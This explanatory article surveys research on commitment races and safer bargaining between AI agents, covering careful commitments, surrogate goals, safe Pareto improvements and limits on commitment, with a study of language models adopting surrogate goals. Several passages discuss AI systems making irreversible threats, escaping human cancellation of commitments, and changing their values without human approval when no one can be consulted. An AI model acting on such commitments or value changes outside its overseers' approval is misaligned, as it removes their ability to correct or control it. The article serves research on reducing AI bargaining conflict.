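**Some parties commit before they can check.** *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 LessWrong post, argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would face no real time pressure. It could think for as long as it liked before committing, provided that it did not simulate the other side to see its commitment. Its main deadline would be when it chose to run that simulation.

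The post also proposed punishments that grow with the size of the clash. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys anything the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, so this small overlap wastes only 6% of the pie. Under the same rule, two demands for 60% would leave each side with 20% and waste the other 60%.

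The author soon became less confident. One problem was that an agent deciding what to do might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately, and what it learns from this may lead it to yield. An agent that fears this has a reason to commit before thinking much further. On 16 April the author described another possible flaw. An agent might do better by yielding to opponents that had made themselves immovable before they could know it would yield. Agents could then still benefit from becoming immovable, and the race to commit might return.

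The post was mainly about superintelligences in distant parts of the universe that reason about each other without meeting. But AI systems on Earth could face ordinary deadlines, such as a rival's next move in a crisis. DiGiovanni adds that systems may enter high-stakes bargaining long before they are superintelligent. Greater intelligence might not solve the problem, since smarter agents can expect smarter opponents who are also looking for an advantage. This premise therefore seems strongest for early systems that compete directly and cannot verify each other quickly.

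**Commitments cannot be undone.** An agent could, however, leave itself room to reconsider. "Updateless" agents follow the policy that looked best from an earlier standpoint, even if later information makes a particular action look bad. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes agents that revise that standpoint and reassess their plan when they become aware of a possibility they had never considered.

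DiGiovanni accepts that this kind of approach could prevent commitments that an agent makes only because it overlooked something. He doubts that it solves the harder problem, in which each side deliberately avoids making its demand depend on the other's. Each may understand the danger and still think the other is likely to back down.

Partial reversibility could still make a large difference. In Dutta (2024), *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, players can retreat from their demands if they accept a penalty. They either agree immediately or reach a deadlock that ends in concessions. A damaging delay is much better than a permanent war, but an AI seeking maximum leverage may avoid commitments it can escape.

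Even people who take the problem seriously do not think disaster is inevitable. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because fair demands are acceptable to a wider range of opponents. Kokotajlo says he is not certain the problem is big, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, starting with simple conversations and moving on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate to other agents. It thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and it is unsure how much it can learn about future models from today's.

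## Proposed ways to keep the benefits and limit the harm

Most proposals leave AI systems free to make commitments but are meant to change which ones they make or what happens when commitments clash. Others would restrict the systems' ability to commit.

### Careful commitments

In the game of Chicken, a driver who commits to dare no matter what leaves the other driver to choose between surrendering and crashing. Clifton suggests a softer version that he calls a careful commitment. Each agent commits to carrying out its threat only if the other refuses a stated split of the prize. If both name the same split, neither has refused, so neither carries out its threat.

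Whether an agent prefers this depends on what it expects otherwise. For that comparison, Clifton uses the equilibrium in which both drivers randomize, where each expects −0.1. Suppose instead both drivers yield and one pays the other *t*. The payer gets −*t* and the other gets *t*, so both do better than −0.1 as long as *t* is below 0.1. Many deals meet this condition, so the drivers must still agree on who pays and how much. If A's commitment requires B to pay 0.05, and B's requires A to pay 0.05, each refuses the other's terms and both get −10.

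A shared formula, such as the Nash bargaining solution, would select a single deal, but only if both agents use it and agree on the payoffs. Suppose A would lose 100 in a crash, but B thinks A would lose 10. A then expects −0.01 from the original game, so it rejects a deal worth −0.05 to A, even though B had good reason to think A would accept.

Clifton calls a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal brittle and suggests that agents could instead commit to a more flexible procedure, such as taking turns making offers. This could help them get past small disagreements, but they would still need a reason to prefer bargaining to the original game. If each driver is confident that the other will yield, each expects a payoff of 1, and no deal can give both of them that much.

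### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017. The target of a possible threat gives its AI agent an extra goal, chosen so that opponents will threaten that goal instead of something the target really values. This approach doesn't require the two sides to agree on a split.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on ads attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his AI agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

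Clifton adds this option to the threat game from the previous section. Target's real payoff comes first, but its agent acts as though both threats would cost Target 10:

| | Threat against true goal | Threat against surrogate goal | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target gives in** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Target resists** | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the agent gives in to either threat 60% of the time. When the threat is against its true goal, Target expects 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × (−10) = −7. With the surrogate, Target expects −3, because refusing no longer causes real harm. Threatener expects 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2 from threatening the true goal and 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1.9 = 2.24 from threatening the surrogate, so it has a reason to switch.

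Threatener will switch from threatening the true goal to threatening the surrogate goal only if the agent gives in to both threats at almost the same rate. If the agent gave in to surrogate threats less than about 59.4% of the time, Threatener would do better by threatening the true goal again. Target has a reason to lower that rate, since it loses nothing when the agent refuses a surrogate threat. Threatener therefore needs evidence that the agent treats the two threats alike.

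Clifton doubts that others will easily identify the goals of advanced AI systems. A system might have to demonstrate its surrogate goal through its behavior, which could interfere with its real goals. He suggests that a zero-knowledge proof might reveal the surrogate goal without revealing how the system will respond to a threat.

Surrogate goals also don't stop extortion. Target still loses 5 whenever its agent gives in, and threats become slightly more attractive. A threat is now worth making if the chance of the agent giving in is above 27.5%, down from 28.6%. Clifton adds that an agent might protect its surrogate goal with another surrogate, and so on. Each new goal would have to be more attractive to threaten than the last, so Target could end up giving away much more.

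Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors unless a restaurant owner buys a directory listing. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. The researchers wanted each model to give in to the money-burning threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

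They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompt:** they explained surrogate goals to the model and asked it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained the model on examples of the desired responses.
- **Three steps:** they used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.
- **Three steps with training:** they used the same process, but fine-tuned a model to do the translation.

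Because the prompts are separate, the model that decides whether to give in is never told that the threat is harmless to its user. If it were told, it might refuse more often.

Fine-tuning produced the closest match, followed closely by the three-step method, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also checked for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' behavior by about 1–5%, and fine-tuning by about 9%. Both methods had little or no effect on scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

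The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all from 2023–2024, and newer models may behave quite differently. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which often refused to do the translation step, so the three-step method produced usable results for 55 of the 101 scenarios. They had to adjust their prompts because some models tended to refuse every threat, while others often gave in even to pointless ones.

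A more basic limitation is that no opponent had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. The experiment showed that a model can treat two threats alike, but it didn't test whether this would persuade anyone to switch threats. The models also had only two choices, to give in or refuse. A real business might answer negative ads with positive ones, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

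### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a concept that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. An SPI is a change to how the parties bargain that can make some of them better off and leaves none worse off, however they would have bargained without it. The parties therefore don't need to agree on what is fair or on who would have won.

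DiGiovanni and colleagues create SPIs with renegotiation programs. These keep their original demands but accept a less harmful outcome if the demands clash and the other side does likewise. In the Scheduling Game, two AI assistants get nothing unless they choose the same meeting slot. Suppose each player puts a stubborn program, which always chooses that player's favorite slot, inside a renegotiation program. The renegotiation program then follows three steps:

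1. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If not, it runs the stubborn program.
2. If the other program can renegotiate, it works out what the two stubborn programs would do. They would choose slots 1 and 2 and miss the meeting.
3. It compares the replacements that the two sides propose. If both propose slot 3, they meet then and each gets 1 instead of 0. If the proposals differ, the original choices stand.

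If player 2 had put a flexible program inside its renegotiation program, the original programs would have agreed on slot 1. Player 1 would still have got 3, so it would have lost nothing by being willing to renegotiate.

The fallback can still be a conflict, as long as it does less damage. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Renegotiation programs could keep both demands but replace the doomsday device with a less destructive struggle for control.

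Choosing a fallback can restart the original dispute, because player 1 might propose slot 1 while player 2 proposes slot 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each program names a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. The players then take an outcome that is in both sets.

Given certain beliefs, players provably lose nothing by accepting enough outcomes to guarantee everyone a minimum payoff. That minimum is a player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2, so each player gets at least 1. In Chicken, a driver's worst efficient outcome is to yield while the other dares, so the most either could lose is 1 instead of 10.

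This offer doesn't reward an opponent for starting a fight, because the opponent gets no more from the fallback than it would have got by giving in completely. But this also makes the guarantee modest. If A and B are dividing 100 and get nothing without a deal, one efficient outcome gives everything to A and another gives everything to B, so the guaranteed minimum for each is zero. The guarantee helps most when fighting is much worse than giving in completely.

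The proof assumes that players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Opponents that don't renegotiate must treat a renegotiation program just as they would the original program inside it. Opponents that do renegotiate must not respond to a more generous offer by withdrawing outcomes that the player would have preferred. Players must also be able to read each other's programs exactly and must commit independently.

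The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to know how far these assumptions can be relaxed. Its unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds if one party commits first, but the Center still needs to check how committing first changes the incentives. Another concern is that a party that opts out may bargain harder against anyone who uses SPIs. It might base its demands on the use of SPIs alone, for fear that examining the other program in detail would leave it open to exploitation.

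Parties that do take part might also raise their demands, because a milder fallback makes a clash less harmful to them. Suppose again that A and B would split 100 evenly if neither locked in a demand for 60. If a clash leaves both with nothing, A gains by locking in when it thinks B is less than 20% likely to lock in too. If an SPI gives each of them 30 after a clash, that threshold rises to 50%. Two parties that would have split evenly might then both lock in and get 30 each instead of 50.

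For this reason, the Center wants an agent to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI. It is also studying a stricter condition, under which the agent must demand only what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would refuse.

Early decisions could rule out SPIs. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal because no one could approve it. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult anyone. It may also be important to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal has a stake in threats against it, and so has reason not to inflate its demands.

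Surrogate goals and renegotiation programs both require others to understand how an agent makes decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) instead look for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) based on promises that others can check afterwards, so that courts or concern for reputation could enforce them. In one method, players agree which real actions each result of a "token game" will lead to, then play it by announcing moves that have no effect by themselves. The token game has the same strategic structure as the original but better payoffs, so both sides benefit if they play it the same way.

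*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments to this method. In one version of Chicken, players 1 and 2 get 6 and 1 if player 1 dares and player 2 yields, but 1 and 5 if player 1 yields and player 2 dares. If the token game ends with player 1 yielding and player 2 daring, the players could carry out the 6 and 1 outcome in reality and have player 1 pay 4 to player 2. Player 1 then gets 2 instead of 1, and player 2 still gets 5.

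In 350,000 randomly generated games, SPIs existed 46.3% of the time when token games included payments, compared with 9.0% without them. But in 71% of the games where payments made an SPI possible, only one player could gain. Payments also made it harder to agree on which SPI to use. Random games may not resemble real disputes, so these figures are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often SPIs will be available in practice.

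### Limits on commitment itself

Developers or governments could also restrict the commitments that AI systems can make, for example by allowing promises but not threats, as courts usually do. Clifton asks how much society would change if people could make any commitment credible, and whether past societies had different rules about this.

A ban on threats could also prevent useful promises, because many of them include a punishment. Tennenholtz's program defects against anything but an exact copy of itself, so a ban on conditional punishment would prohibit it. A narrower rule might allow an agent to threaten only what it would do anyway if there were no deal. This would permit the threat to defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma but not Threatener's punishment, which lowers Threatener's own payoff by 2. But the rule might also forbid a promise to retaliate against an attack, even if the promise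 would prevent the attack.

Agents could instead promise not to take particular harmful actions, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) call disarmament. Others can check whether agents keep this promise by watching their actions. However, finding a suitable set of bans may be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that even deciding whether any set of bans would produce an SPI is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every large case quickly.

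Another approach is to make commitments revisable or let a human cancel them. In the threat game, Target gives in only if it thinks Threatener has more than a 50% chance of following through. A human who cancelled most commitments at random would therefore make the threat useless.

The same policy could also prevent a peace deal. In the territory dispute where A is declining, B promises to keep to a 60/40 split after it becomes stronger. A gets 60 if the promise holds and at most 30 if it doesn't, but could get 50 by attacking now. A accepts the deal only if the chance of cancellation is below one third. If overseers cancelled 40% of all commitments, A would reject the peace deal, but the threat would still work.

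With other payoffs, the threat might fail first. But human oversight is much more useful if others expect overseers to stop threats and uphold promises, which they may not do. An AI system's owner might profit from its threats, and Clifton doesn't expect human overseers to use rational bargaining strategies consistently. Requiring approval would slow commitments down and give rivals time to object, but it could also disadvantage a supervised system against one that can commit immediately.

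Agents can break commitments backed by reputation, but others may then trust them less. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Public promises might help, since breaking them would damage the country's reputation. But if AI gave the United States overwhelming power, the gains from breaking a promise could outweigh that damage. Its leaders or their intentions might also change. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible or whether the United States would abuse it.

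Reputation may therefore be least reliable for the most important promises. It can also make threats more credible, because targets have more reason to believe an agent that regularly carries out its threats.

Research on commitment could also cause harm. Clifton warns that a better understanding of credibility may make threats more effective and more likely. For example, a technique for proving that an agent has a surrogate goal might also help prove that it will punish anyone who refuses its demands. He adds that naively using idealized models of rationality may do more harm than good, as some critics say happened in Cold War strategy.

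The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that its efforts to preserve the option of using SPIs could backfire, for example by delaying commitments that would have supported SPIs. Partly for this reason, it plans to focus on clear reasoning failures in AI models instead of trying to change their bargaining behavior more broadly.
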